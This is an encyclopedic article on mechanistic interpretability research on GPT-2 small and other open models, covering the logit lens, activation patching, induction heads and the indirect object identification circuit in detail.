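# Mechanistic interpretability research on GPT-2 small and other aging open models, 2019 to 2026

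## The models and the first tools, 2019 to 2022

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behavior by the computations inside it. People choose how a network learns, but training sets its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that are adjusted until the outputs are good, and nobody writes down what any of them is for. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare the work to trying to turn a compiled program back into readable source code. Interpretability research has progressed more slowly than the building of new networks. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it.

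OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 small in February 2019. Its weights are public and have not changed since, so a result from 2020 still applies in 2026, and later work can build on it. Researchers could have many findings about the model and still understand it poorly, because each finding could describe a shallow mechanism, a computation of few steps that determines one next token on a narrow kind of prompt. Findings would show deeper understanding if they explained a large share of what the model does on ordinary text, including the parts of the network that have resisted analysis, and if they held up when other people re-tested them with other methods. Better still, they would let a researcher predict the model's output on inputs that nobody had tried. How well researchers understand GPT-2 small also bears on a policy dispute over whether a pause in frontier AI would let alignment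 research catch up.

### The models

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, as a model trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI held back the full model for fear of malicious use and gave researchers a much smaller one, GPT-2 small, instead. OpenAI put its size at 124 million parameters (adjustable numbers). Hugging Face, whose software library many researchers use to load the model, lists the rest of the configuration as 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, vectors of 768 numbers, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a maximum input of 1,024 tokens. The model has 144 heads in total, few enough for one person to look at them all.

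OpenAI published only the finished GPT-2 small, so outside researchers cannot study how it changed during training or check a hypothesis against its exact training text. They can do both with the Pythia models, which the nonprofit EleutherAI released in 2023. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2023) describes 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with two models of each size. One was trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and the other on the Pile with near-duplicates removed. All models trained on the same version received the same text in the same order. Each model has 154 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, ten of them from the first 512 steps. The 160-million-parameter Pythia has the same 12 layers, 12 heads and 768 dimensions as GPT-2 small.

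Checkpoints also let researchers see when a correlation appears during training, which the final weights alone don't show. Biderman and colleagues found that after 65,000 training steps, 45% of the way through, the Pythia models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on questions whose terms were common in the training text. Earlier checkpoints showed no such link, and the smaller models mostly lacked it throughout training.

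Google introduced the Gemma 2 family in the summer of 2024, in sizes from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters (*Gemma 2*, 2024). The models became a standard subject of interpretability research mostly through work on sparse autoencoders.

Researchers had practical reasons to stay with such models. Open weights let them read and alter any number inside the network, which a company's paid interface does not allow. Cost matters at least as much. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, estimated that training a model of GPT-2's class from scratch then cost about $20, and running one is cheaper still. The field also relies on experiments such as switching off every head in turn. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, point out that the computation this takes grows faster than the model does, since a bigger model has more heads and each test needs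 its own run. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia has ten times as many heads as the 160-million-parameter one and, excluding embedding tables, about 133 times as many parameters, so the same experiment takes on the order of 1,300 times the computation.

Shared software gave researchers another reason to use these models. TransformerLens, a free Python library that Neel Nanda began in 2022, lets a user record or overwrite any internal value of GPT-2, Pythia or Gemma 2 in a few lines of code. Everyone also has the same GPT-2 small, so two groups that write about "head 5.1" (layer 5, head 1, counting from zero) mean the same roughly 200,000 weights and can check each other's results.

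The value of studying an old model depends on what researchers call universality, the extent to which different models develop the same internal parts. If they do, work on small models transfers to large ones. Olsson and colleagues quote an earlier essay saying that otherwise researchers would have to pick a few socially important models and "hope they stop changing every year". GPT-2 small no longer changes, but it now matters almost entirely as an object of study.

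### Inside a transformer

All of these models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. GPT-2 small looks each token up in a table to get a vector of 768 numbers, adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, and passes the sum through its layers. The running vector at each position is the residual stream. Layers never overwrite it; each one reads from it, computes something and adds the result. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update at layer *l* as

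$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + f^{l}$$

where *h* is the residual stream at one position, *a* is what the layer's attention heads add and *f* is what its MLP layer adds. At the end the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix, the unembedding, to get a score for each of the 50,257 tokens. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax exponentiates them and scales them into probabilities, so a logit difference of 3 between two tokens makes the first about 20 times as likely as the second.

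Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers. After accounting for a rescaling step called layer normalization, researchers can calculate how much each part contributed directly to a given token's score. Much of the work on GPT-2 small starts from this breakdown.

Attention heads are the only parts that move information between positions. Elhage and colleagues showed that a head's work splits into two pieces that one can study separately. The first, the QK circuit (for "query" and "key"), fixes where the head reads from. It computes a query vector from the current position and a key vector from every position up to and including that one, takes the dot product of the query with each key, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1. A head "attends to" a position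 when it gives that position a large weight. The second piece, the OV circuit (for "output" and "value"), fixes what the head copies from the positions it attends to and how that changes the stream. In symbols, the head adds to position *i*

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position *j* and $A_{ij}$ the attention weight. Only the query and key matrices affect how *A* depends on the streams, and only $W_O$ and $W_V$ affect what travels. With a weight of 0.9 on "cat" and 0.1 on "the", the head adds nine parts of whatever its OV circuit extracts from "cat" to one part of what it extracts from "the". Each head in GPT-2 small works through just 64 dimensions, so heads can write to separate regions of the 768-dimensional stream and leave one another alone.

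An MLP layer processes each position separately. In GPT-2 small it has 3,072 neurons, four times the width of the residual stream. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream, applies a fixed nonlinear function, and adds a vector back to the stream in proportion to the result. If the attention weights are held fixed, an attention head only does matrix multiplication, so researchers can multiply several heads together to see their joint effect. The nonlinear function in an MLP layer prevents them from doing the same there. Elhage and colleagues called their lack of progress on MLP layers a major weakness of their work, and noted that these layers hold two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. They estimated that less than the remaining third can be understood from attention alone, because many heads also exchange information with MLP layers.

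### The logit lens

If every layer adds to one running sum, then the sum halfway through the network already has the right shape to go through the unembedding. In 2020 a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, tried this on GPT-2 and called it the logit lens. Rai and colleagues give the formula:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h^{l}) = \text{LayerNorm}(h^{l})\, W_U$$

with $W_U$ the unembedding matrix. Nothing needs training, and the output is a ranked list of tokens for every layer and position.

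On GPT-2 the lists made sense. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense, but later ones predicted words of the right part of speech, then more plausible words, and the final answer was often near the top long before the last layer. In one exception, a text used the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeated "when people say". The largest GPT-2 model correctly predicted "plasma", but the word reached first place only in the last few layers. The network had stored the earlier word somewhere and retrieved it late, and the lens could not show where or how.

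The logit lens can list the likely tokens at layer 6, but it doesn't show which heads or MLP layers put that information in the residual stream, or whether later layers use it. The method also depends on the model keeping its information in a similar format from layer to layer. GPT-2, the first model it was tried on, happened to suit it better than some others did. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reported that the lens fails to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and proposed a trained version.

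### Reading very small transformers from their weights

Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic wanted to understand the individual parts of a transformer. To do this, they studied unrealistically simple transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers.

A transformer with zero layers has only a direct path from the current token to the next, so the best it can do is store pair statistics, such as the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack". A model with one layer of attention heads can be written as the sum of that direct path and one term per head. Each head's term is roughly a large table of what the paper calls skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "A … B C" in which an earlier token A and the current token B together raise the odds of C. By a measure based on the eigenvalues of their OV circuits, 10 of the 12 heads in one such model mostly did copying, which means they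 raised the odds of a token that had already appeared.

The tables explain some errors that look like noise in the model's output. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This happens because the QK circuit handles the pair (keep, in) and the OV circuit handles the pair (keep, mind), and no part of the head represents all three words together.

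"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reported that no "algorithmic mystery" remained in the one-layer model, but compared this understanding to the kind one has of a giant linear regression or a large database. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one head's expanded OV table has about 2.5 billion entries, too many for anyone to hold in mind, even though this was the simplest transformer with any attention in it.

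Adding a second layer lets its heads use the output of the first layer's heads. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition when the earlier head's output feeds the later head's keys, and Q-composition when it feeds the queries. In the two-layer model they analyzed, K-composition was used mainly to form induction heads.

### Ablation and activation patching

Multiplying out weights no longer works once a model has MLP layers, so researchers studied GPT-2 small by experimenting on the running model. The two basic experiments are ablation, which removes a part's contribution and measures what the model then does worse, and activation patching, which copies an internal value from one run into another and measures what changes.

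This example uses two prompts, "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and measures the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic for a single head.

| Run | "Paris" | "Rome" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| France prompt, untouched | 15 | 10 | +5 |
| France prompt, head's output set to zero | 11.5 | 10 | +1.5 |
| France prompt, head's output set to its average over many prompts | 13 | 10 | +3 |
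| Italy prompt, untouched | 10 | 14 | −4 |
| Italy prompt, head's output copied in from the France run | 13 | 12.5 | +0.5 |

Setting the head's output to zero lowers the score by 3.5 points. Setting it to its average lowers the score by only 2, so the other 1.5 points came from something the head adds on any prompt, perhaps a bias toward the more common word. The two figures measure different effects, so a paper that reports "the effect of ablating the head" has to state which kind of ablation it used.

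The effect of the patch is the change it causes divided by the whole gap between the two prompts, (0.5 − (−4)) / (5 − (−4)) = 0.5. Copying one head's output therefore carried half of the difference between France and Italy into the other run. This is stronger evidence than a high attention weight or a clear logit-lens reading, because the experimenter changed one thing and the output changed as a result. Since the two prompts differ only in the country, the comparison also excludes parts of the model that only support the sentence's grammar.

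Both methods can give misleading results. Olsson and colleagues note that if two heads do similar jobs, each may look unimportant when removed alone because the other still does the job. Removing a head can also push an MLP layer's neurons outside their usual range, which damages the output even if the head had no role in the behavior.

### The induction head, step by step

An induction head raises the probability that the model gives to token B after token A if A was followed by B earlier in the text. Rai and colleagues give the example of a surname that the tokenizer splits into pieces. After "Mr D urs ley was thin and bold. Mr D", the next token should be "urs". In the two-layer model of Elhage and colleagues, this behavior takes two heads.

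1. In the first layer, a previous-token head acts at every position. At "urs" it attends to the token just before, "D", and copies D's identity into a separate region of the residual stream. The vector at "urs" now encodes two facts: the token here is "urs", and the token before it was "D".
2. In the second layer, at the second "D", the induction head computes its query from the current token, "D". Its keys come from the region that the previous-token head wrote to. The best match is the position whose preceding token was "D", which is the position of "urs", so the head attends there.
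3. The induction head's OV circuit copies the token it finds at that position and raises the logit of "urs".

A one-layer model cannot do this, because a head scores each pair of positions using only what is stored at those two positions, and the position of "urs" holds no information about "D" until an earlier head writes it there. The procedure works for any tokens A and B. To check this, Elhage and colleagues gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of English is useless, and the heads still attended to the right positions.

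The first account was incomplete even for this two-layer network with no MLPs. The team later found that a software bug had affected the diagram of which heads feed which. The corrected version shows two of the induction heads drawing on a head that attends to the last several tokens, as well as on the previous-token head. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, tested the simple account in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. Scherlis replaced the attention scores in similar two-layer models with idealized ones and measured how much of the increase in loss from ablating each head this recovered. For the previous-token head, the idealized version recovered 99%. For the induction head, a rule that attends to exact "A B … A" matches and otherwise to the first token recovered about 65%. Adding longer matches recovered another 10%, which left about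 a quarter of the head's contribution unexplained.

### How far the evidence reached

Olsson and colleagues made the much larger claim that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They used "in-context learning" to mean that a model predicts later tokens better than early ones because it has more text to go on. They measured it as the drop in loss (the average penalty for poor predictions) from the 50th token to the 500th. They followed 34 models, ranging from one layer to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, through training and ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads.

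In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning emerged suddenly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Before this window, it reduced loss by less than 0.15 nats. Afterward, the reduction stayed at about 0.4 nats, which corresponds to a probability on the correct token about one and a half times as high. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models showed neither change.

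Two things that appear together may share a cause, so the team next intervened on the architecture. They let each head blend a token's key with the key of the token before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

where training sets the proportion σ(α). This gives a single layer what otherwise needs a previous-token head. One-layer models with blended keys now developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than before. The result shows that induction is enough to produce the jump. It does not rule out that large models use other means as well.

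The ablations were the most direct test. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Removing them also clearly reduced it in small models with MLP layers, but heads and MLP layers acting together can also produce in-context learning in those models. The authors therefore treated the result as only suggestive evidence that induction heads account for most of it. They had no ablations for the full-scale models, where a complete set would have taken too much compute. They graded their evidence as follows.

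| Models | Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | They contribute most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attention only | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| Small, with MLP layers | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Large | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

The evidence for the large models was the matching timing, seen in only 14 or 15 snapshots per model, and a handful of examples. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head that passes the random-token test also attends to the matching word across English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another, given lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same category, such as month and fruit or color and fruit. Such heads suggest that the rule "find something similar earlier and copy what followed" can apply well beyond literal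 repetition. But the team could not reverse-engineer them, because they depend on what MLP layers have already computed.

The paper also gives the most plausible rival explanation, which is that the sudden change might be the moment when a network first learns to chain attention heads across layers. Induction heads would then be one of several results of that change, and larger models, which have more heads, might have many others.

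Olsson and colleagues report a puzzle that limits the claim further. The in-context learning score, the quantity that induction heads explain best, came out nearly the same for a two-layer model and for the 13-billion-parameter one. Large models do predict better throughout a text, but they gain most of their lead within the first ten tokens, before there is much to copy. Olsson and colleagues add that the same gain may be harder to achieve when predictions are already good, so equal scores need not mean that the models use the same mechanisms.

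GPT-2 was a minor part of this work. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student in Amsterdam, applied the behavioral test to public models and found likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, mostly from the middle layers on. In GPT-2 XL, the largest version, head 20 of layer 21 attended from nearly every token of a repeated paragraph to the token that had followed it the first time. The test shows what such a head does but not how it does it, and the mechanism in GPT-2 may differ from the one in the toy model. Olsson and colleagues reported signs of a second method in GPT-2. In a sequence A B ... A, an earlier head at the second A attends to the first A and copies its position rather than its identity. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one in its query and attends to the token there.

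This "pointer arithmetic" requires position information in the residual stream. GPT-2 puts it there, but Pythia models encode position inside the attention computation instead. A full account of induction in GPT-2 small may therefore not apply to the Pythia model of the same shape, even if both models pass the same test. Two years after the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) still wrote in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* that relatively little was known about how induction heads differ from one another and how they emerge.

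## The indirect object identification circuit, late 2022

By 2022 researchers had found likely induction heads in GPT-2, but they had traced complete behaviors only in much simpler transformers. In November of that year, Wang, Variengien and three colleagues from Redwood Research and UC Berkeley published *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which explained how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects in ordinary English, from the prompt to the predicted token. They sorted 26 attention heads into seven classes and described how each class passes information to the next. They called the result a circuit, meaning a subset of a model's parts and connections that carries out one behavior.

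### The task and the prompts

GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". John is the subject of the second clause and Mary is its indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang and colleagues chose it because it is meaningful in English and because a short procedure solves it: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining one.

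They generated prompts from 15 templates, filling the slots from lists of 100 English first names and 20 common words for places and objects, all single tokens. The templates describe different scenarios, such as commuting or a long argument, but all name two people, repeat one of the names and stop at the word "to". Each template comes in two orders. If A is the indirect object and B the subject, the example above is a BABA prompt (John, Mary, John, then Mary as the answer), and "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is an ABBA prompt. With both orders in the data, a rule such as "predict the second name" fails half the time.

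The measure of success is the logit difference, the logit of the indirect object minus that of the subject. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one on 99.3% of prompts and gave the right name an average probability of 49%.

Most of the remaining probability goes to words other than the two names. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook that partly replicates the work, shows this for one sentence about John, Mary and a bottle of milk. The model gives "Mary" 70%, "the" 4.7%, "John" 4.5% and "them" 4.1%. The logit difference compares only the two names, so the circuit explains how the model chooses between them but not how it predicts that a name should come next.

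The team wrote a second set of prompts, called ABC prompts, from the same templates but with three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". No name repeats, so the prompts lack the information that the task depends on, and no answer is clearly right. To ablate a head, the team replaced its output with its average output over ABC prompts from the same template. This preserves what the head contributes to the grammar at that point in the sentence and erases its information about the repeated name.

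The choice of prompts to average over makes a large difference. At first, the team averaged over the IOI prompts themselves, and ablating the heads that detect the repeated name seemed to have little effect. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so the average still contained the information that a name was repeated, though not which one.

### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching lets the effects of a patched head spread through everything downstream. If the answer changes, the head may have affected the output directly or through later heads. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to separate these cases by measuring the effect of one sending head on one chosen receiver. For example, it can test whether head 8.6 influences the query of head 9.9, which helps determine where 9.9 attends.

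1. Run the model on an IOI prompt and on the matching ABC prompt, and save every activation from both runs.
2. Run the IOI prompt again. Give head 8.6 its output from the ABC run and hold every other head at its saved IOI value. Let the MLP layers and layer normalization recompute. Record the query that 9.9 would now form.
3. Run the IOI prompt a last time with nothing changed except that 9.9 uses the recorded query. Let everything after it respond as usual, and measure the logit difference.

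Freezing the other heads in step 2 blocks every route from head 8.6 to head 9.9 that passes through a third head. Routes through MLP layers stay open, so a "direct" effect in this work can include their contribution. When the receiver is the final residual stream, the same procedure measures a head's direct effect on the logits. The team averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

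GPT-2 small has too many connections to study one by one. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, put the number at 32,000 when the units are whole heads and MLP layers. Wang and colleagues avoided most of them by starting at the output. They looked for the heads that write the answer, then the heads that feed those, and so on back to the names. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), also at Redwood, extended the technique in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* to test hypotheses that involve any number of paths at once.

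### The seven classes of heads

The table shows how the circuit processes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", roughly in the order of the model's computation. The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends to | Writes | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | that this name is a repeat, and where it stood before | S-inhibition heads |
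| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "and" | first "John" | that the preceding token was "John" | induction heads |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "and" | the same kind of signal as the duplicate token heads | S-inhibition heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | which name and which position to avoid | queries of the name movers |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | "Mary" | the output |
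| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" | the opposite of "Mary" | the output |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | the names, in varying proportions | little, until someone ablates the name movers | the output |

Published counts of the heads differ. The November 2022 paper lists these 26, but the abstracts of *Interpretability in the Wild* for a NeurIPS workshop that year and for ICLR 2023, which accepted the paper, both give 28. The higher number is probably older. Both 28-head abstracts share wording that the 26-head paper lacks, including a description of IOI as a task "that requires logical reasoning", and a conference listing can easily keep the original abstract after the paper is revised. Neither abstract lists the heads, so the two extra ones cannot be identified from them.

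### Tracing the circuit back from the output

Wang and colleagues first patched each head's direct path to the logits at the final "to". Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, so these heads push the output toward the right name. Patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it, so those two push the output away from the right name.

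The team guessed that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 copy whichever name they attend to, and called them name movers. On IOI prompts, these heads put an average of 59% of their attention on the indirect object. The more attention they gave a name, the more they raised its logit, with a correlation above 0.81. To test the heads outside the IOI setting, the team took the residual stream at a name, just after the first MLP layer, and passed it through a head's OV matrix and the unembedding, as if the head attended only to that name. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for all three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

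The two negative name movers also attend to names, but they lower the logit of whatever they attend to. They pass the copying test 98% of the time when the sign of the OV matrix is reversed. "Interpretability in the Wild" speculates that such heads let the model hedge, since training penalizes confident mistakes heavily, but it does not test the idea. Later work explained the heads more fully.

Name movers copy "John" as readily as "Mary", so the model's answer depends on what directs their attention. Attention depends on queries and keys. The team concentrated on the queries because "Mary" comes early in the sentence, before anything shows who will be giving the drink, so its key can contain little task-specific information. Using path patching, the team found four heads that influence the name movers' queries, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When the team patched all four at once, the name movers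 shifted attention from "Mary" to the first "John". These S-inhibition heads therefore normally keep the name movers from attending to "John".

An S-inhibition head could do this by passing on the name to avoid, the position to avoid, or both. To separate the two signals, the team replaced the outputs of all four heads with their outputs on altered prompts. For the running example, an altered prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which still repeats "John" but moves its first occurrence to the other position. Other altered prompts used random names in the original pattern, or made Mary the giver. The table shows the resulting logit differences between "Mary" and "John".

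| Name signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original (John) | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted (Mary) | 1.77 | −3.16 |

With the position signal inverted and the name signal intact, the model prefers the wrong name. The six results nearly fit a simple sum,

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, s_{\text{name}}$$

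where $s_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the inverted one, and $s_{\text{name}}$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, random and inverted name. The average error is 7% of the normal logit difference. The position signal therefore has more than twice the weight of the name signal. The position also appears to be relative ("so many tokens back") and not absolute. When the team took the S-inhibition outputs from prompts with a longer opening but the same distance between the two "Johns", the logit difference stayed the same, at 3.57 against 3.56.

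The S-inhibition heads give about half of their attention to the second "John" and very little to the first, so some earlier head must have written the first one's position at the second. Using path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values, the team found four such heads. Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from the second "John" to the first, and the team called them duplicate token heads. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend from the second "John" to the "and" that followed the first, as induction heads do. Induction heads depend on previous-token heads. The team then patched into the keys of 5.5 and 6.9 and found 2.2 and 4.11, which attend mainly to the preceding token.

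All of these heads keep similar roles on text unrelated to names. On a sequence of 100 random tokens repeated once, heads 2.2 and 4.11 had the highest previous-token scores in the model. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five best at induction, and 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three best at finding an earlier copy of the current token.

In the IOI circuit, however, the induction heads have a role that nobody had described before. An induction head normally raises the probability of the token that followed the current token the last time it appeared, which here would be "and". In this circuit, its output gives the S-inhibition heads the position of the first "John". The team tested this by patching the outputs of the induction and duplicate token heads from prompts with altered positions. This lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves did.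 Changing the repeated name while keeping its position lowered it by less than 8% as much. The team did not investigate how an induction head turns its attention to "and" into a signal for the position of "John".

The evidence for the remaining early heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, is weaker. These heads act on the S-inhibition heads' keys, and their attention is more diffuse. Head 5.8, for instance, puts less than 10% of its attention on "and". The authors labeled all three "fuzzy" and hypothesized that they amplify the position signal.

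### The backup heads

To check that they had found all the name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated the three they knew of. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although the model should have lost most of its ability to favor "Mary" if those three were the only name movers.

The rest of the network had compensated. Heads that had contributed slightly before the ablation now wrote most of the answer. The negative name movers suppressed it less, and 10.7 even began to promote it. The team took the eight most influential of the newly contributing heads that belonged to no other class and named them backup name movers. The cutoff, an effect of at least 2%, was arbitrary by their own account. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both people and copy both, one attends more to the first "John", and one attends to the subject of the clause and writes against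 it.

"Interpretability in the Wild" suggested that the substitute heads might result from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network at each step and so rewards a network for having spares. The paper left both the reason and the mechanism open, and later studies explained more of it. The finding confirmed Olsson and colleagues' warning that ablation can understate a head's role, since some of the substitutes took over only after the ablation.

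### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

This much redundancy also makes it hard to tell when a circuit is finished. Wang and colleagues proposed three numerical criteria. Let *M* be the whole model, *C* the circuit, and *F*(*X*) the average logit difference over IOI prompts after ablating every head outside a set *X*. The circuit includes each head only at the token position where it performs its function, so the test ablates head 0.1, for example, everywhere except at the second "John".

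Faithfulness compares the circuit alone with the whole model:

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

The gap between the circuit's average score and the model's was 0.46, or 13% of the model's 3.56, and the usual summary is that the circuit recovers 87% of the model's performance. Because the formula averages scores across prompts before comparing them, errors on different prompts can cancel out. If the model scored 5 and 2 on two prompts and the circuit scored 2 and 5, the gap would be zero, even though the circuit matched the model on neither prompt.

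Faithfulness also misses duplicates. Suppose a model contains two separate mechanisms for the same job and either one is enough. A researcher who finds only one of them has a perfectly faithful circuit and half of the explanation. Completeness addresses this by requiring that the circuit and the model stay alike under damage. For every set *K* of heads in the circuit, the following difference should be small:

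$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

Let *K* be the mechanism the researcher found. If *K* is removed from both the circuit and the model, the circuit can no longer do the task, but the model still can because it has another mechanism. The large difference in performance shows that the circuit is missing that mechanism.

Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. The team tried random subsets and whole classes, and on these the circuit looked complete. They then searched for bad cases by building *K* one head at a time, each time picking a few candidates at random and adding the one with the largest effect. This search found sets with a difference of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's logit difference. With those heads removed, the circuit behaves very differently from the model, so it fails the hardest version of the completeness test. One such set consists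 of 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5 and 2.2, which come from three classes. The team could not explain the failures or say what they had in common.

Minimality requires every head to earn its place. For each head *v* there should be some set *K* of other heads in the circuit such that, once *K* is gone, removing *v* as well makes a clear difference:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

Removing other heads first is necessary because heads in the same class can compensate for one another's removal. For example, the circuit still reaches a logit difference of 1.90 without the duplicate token heads 0.10 and 3.0. Removing 0.1 as well lowers it to 0.60, a drop equal to 37% of the model's score. Every head in the circuit passed, but a small effect was enough to pass, since the backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 each made a difference of about 1%.

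The team also scored a simpler circuit with no negative, backup or fuzzy heads. It has 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit, and its faithfulness gap was smaller, at 0.1. But it matched the model less well than the full circuit did when the team removed random sets or whole classes of heads, because the model had backup heads that the simpler circuit lacked. Under the targeted search for the worst cases, the two circuits failed about equally badly.

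Variengien, the paper's second author, later put the circuit through a stricter test called causal scrubbing. The test keeps correct information only on the connections included in an explanation, and gives every other path values from a prompt with different names. The circuit recovered 50% of the logit difference in this test, down from 87%, and 22% when the test also excluded MLP layers from the paths between heads. Both results varied enormously from prompt to prompt. Variengien thought the circuit was probably one of the best small sets of paths one could pick, but that many other paths, which nobody can describe briefly, also matter.

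### Prompts designed to break the circuit

An explanation of a mechanism should also predict where the mechanism fails. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" after the prompt introduces the two people and before John gives something away. As a control, they inserted the same kind of sentence about John, which adds as much text but leaves "Mary" unrepeated.

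| Prompts | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IOI prompts | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence about the subject | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence about the indirect object | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

As predicted, the error rate rose by a factor of more than 30, and the control rules out the extra sentence itself as the cause. This is the closest the work comes to predicting the model's output on untried inputs. The authors gave the result little emphasis because the trick is simple enough that someone could have found it by trial and error without knowing about the circuit.

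The three-step procedure gives no answer when both names repeat, because it discards both. In the same table, GPT-2 small still ranks the right name higher on more than three quarters of these prompts, so it must use something that the procedure leaves out. "Interpretability in the Wild" reports that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John" on these prompts, but it does not explain how the model then picks the right name.

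### What the circuit leaves out

The circuit includes 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. Wang and colleagues count each head at only one position in the sentence, so they put the circuit's share at 1.1% of all head-position pairs. The 26 heads hold about 5 million of the model's 124 million parameters, or 4%.

These small shares make the circuit look more self-sufficient than it is. Every faithfulness test left the embedding tables, the layer normalization and all 12 MLP layers running, and the MLP layers alone have about eleven times as many parameters as the 26 heads. The team's ablations show that the task depends on the MLP layers. Ablating the first one makes the model prefer the wrong name. Ablating any other single MLP layer does little harm, but ablating all eleven of the others together lowers the logit difference to −1.1, about as bad as ablating the first. Those eleven layers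 therefore contain something necessary that, like the name movers, has backups. The team focused on attention because only heads can move a name from one position to another, and left the MLP layers for future work. Elhage and colleagues had already identified MLP layers as the main gap in the earlier theory.

The evidence also comes from one narrow family of sentences. All results are averages over the 15 templates, so they can't show whether the model uses a different mechanism for some templates or names. The team did not test passives, questions, three-person stories or sentences that end in a word other than "to".

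The circuit's parts are whole attention heads. The team showed that S-inhibition heads send a name signal and a position signal, but could not show how the 768 numbers of the residual stream encode "John" or "eight tokens back". They called the nature of these signals one of the most interesting open questions. Their definition of a circuit uses coarser parts than an older one, in which the parts are meaningful directions inside the network.

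Wang and colleagues also worked almost entirely from the running model rather than its weights. For the two-layer transformers, Elhage and colleagues had multiplied out the matrices to show why a head behaves as an induction head. Wang and colleagues did not have time for the corresponding checks of whether a duplicate token head's QK matrix matches identical tokens and whether its OV matrix copies position information. They also could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". They showed what the heads do on IOI prompts, but did not derive that behavior from the parameters or explain why training produced these heads.

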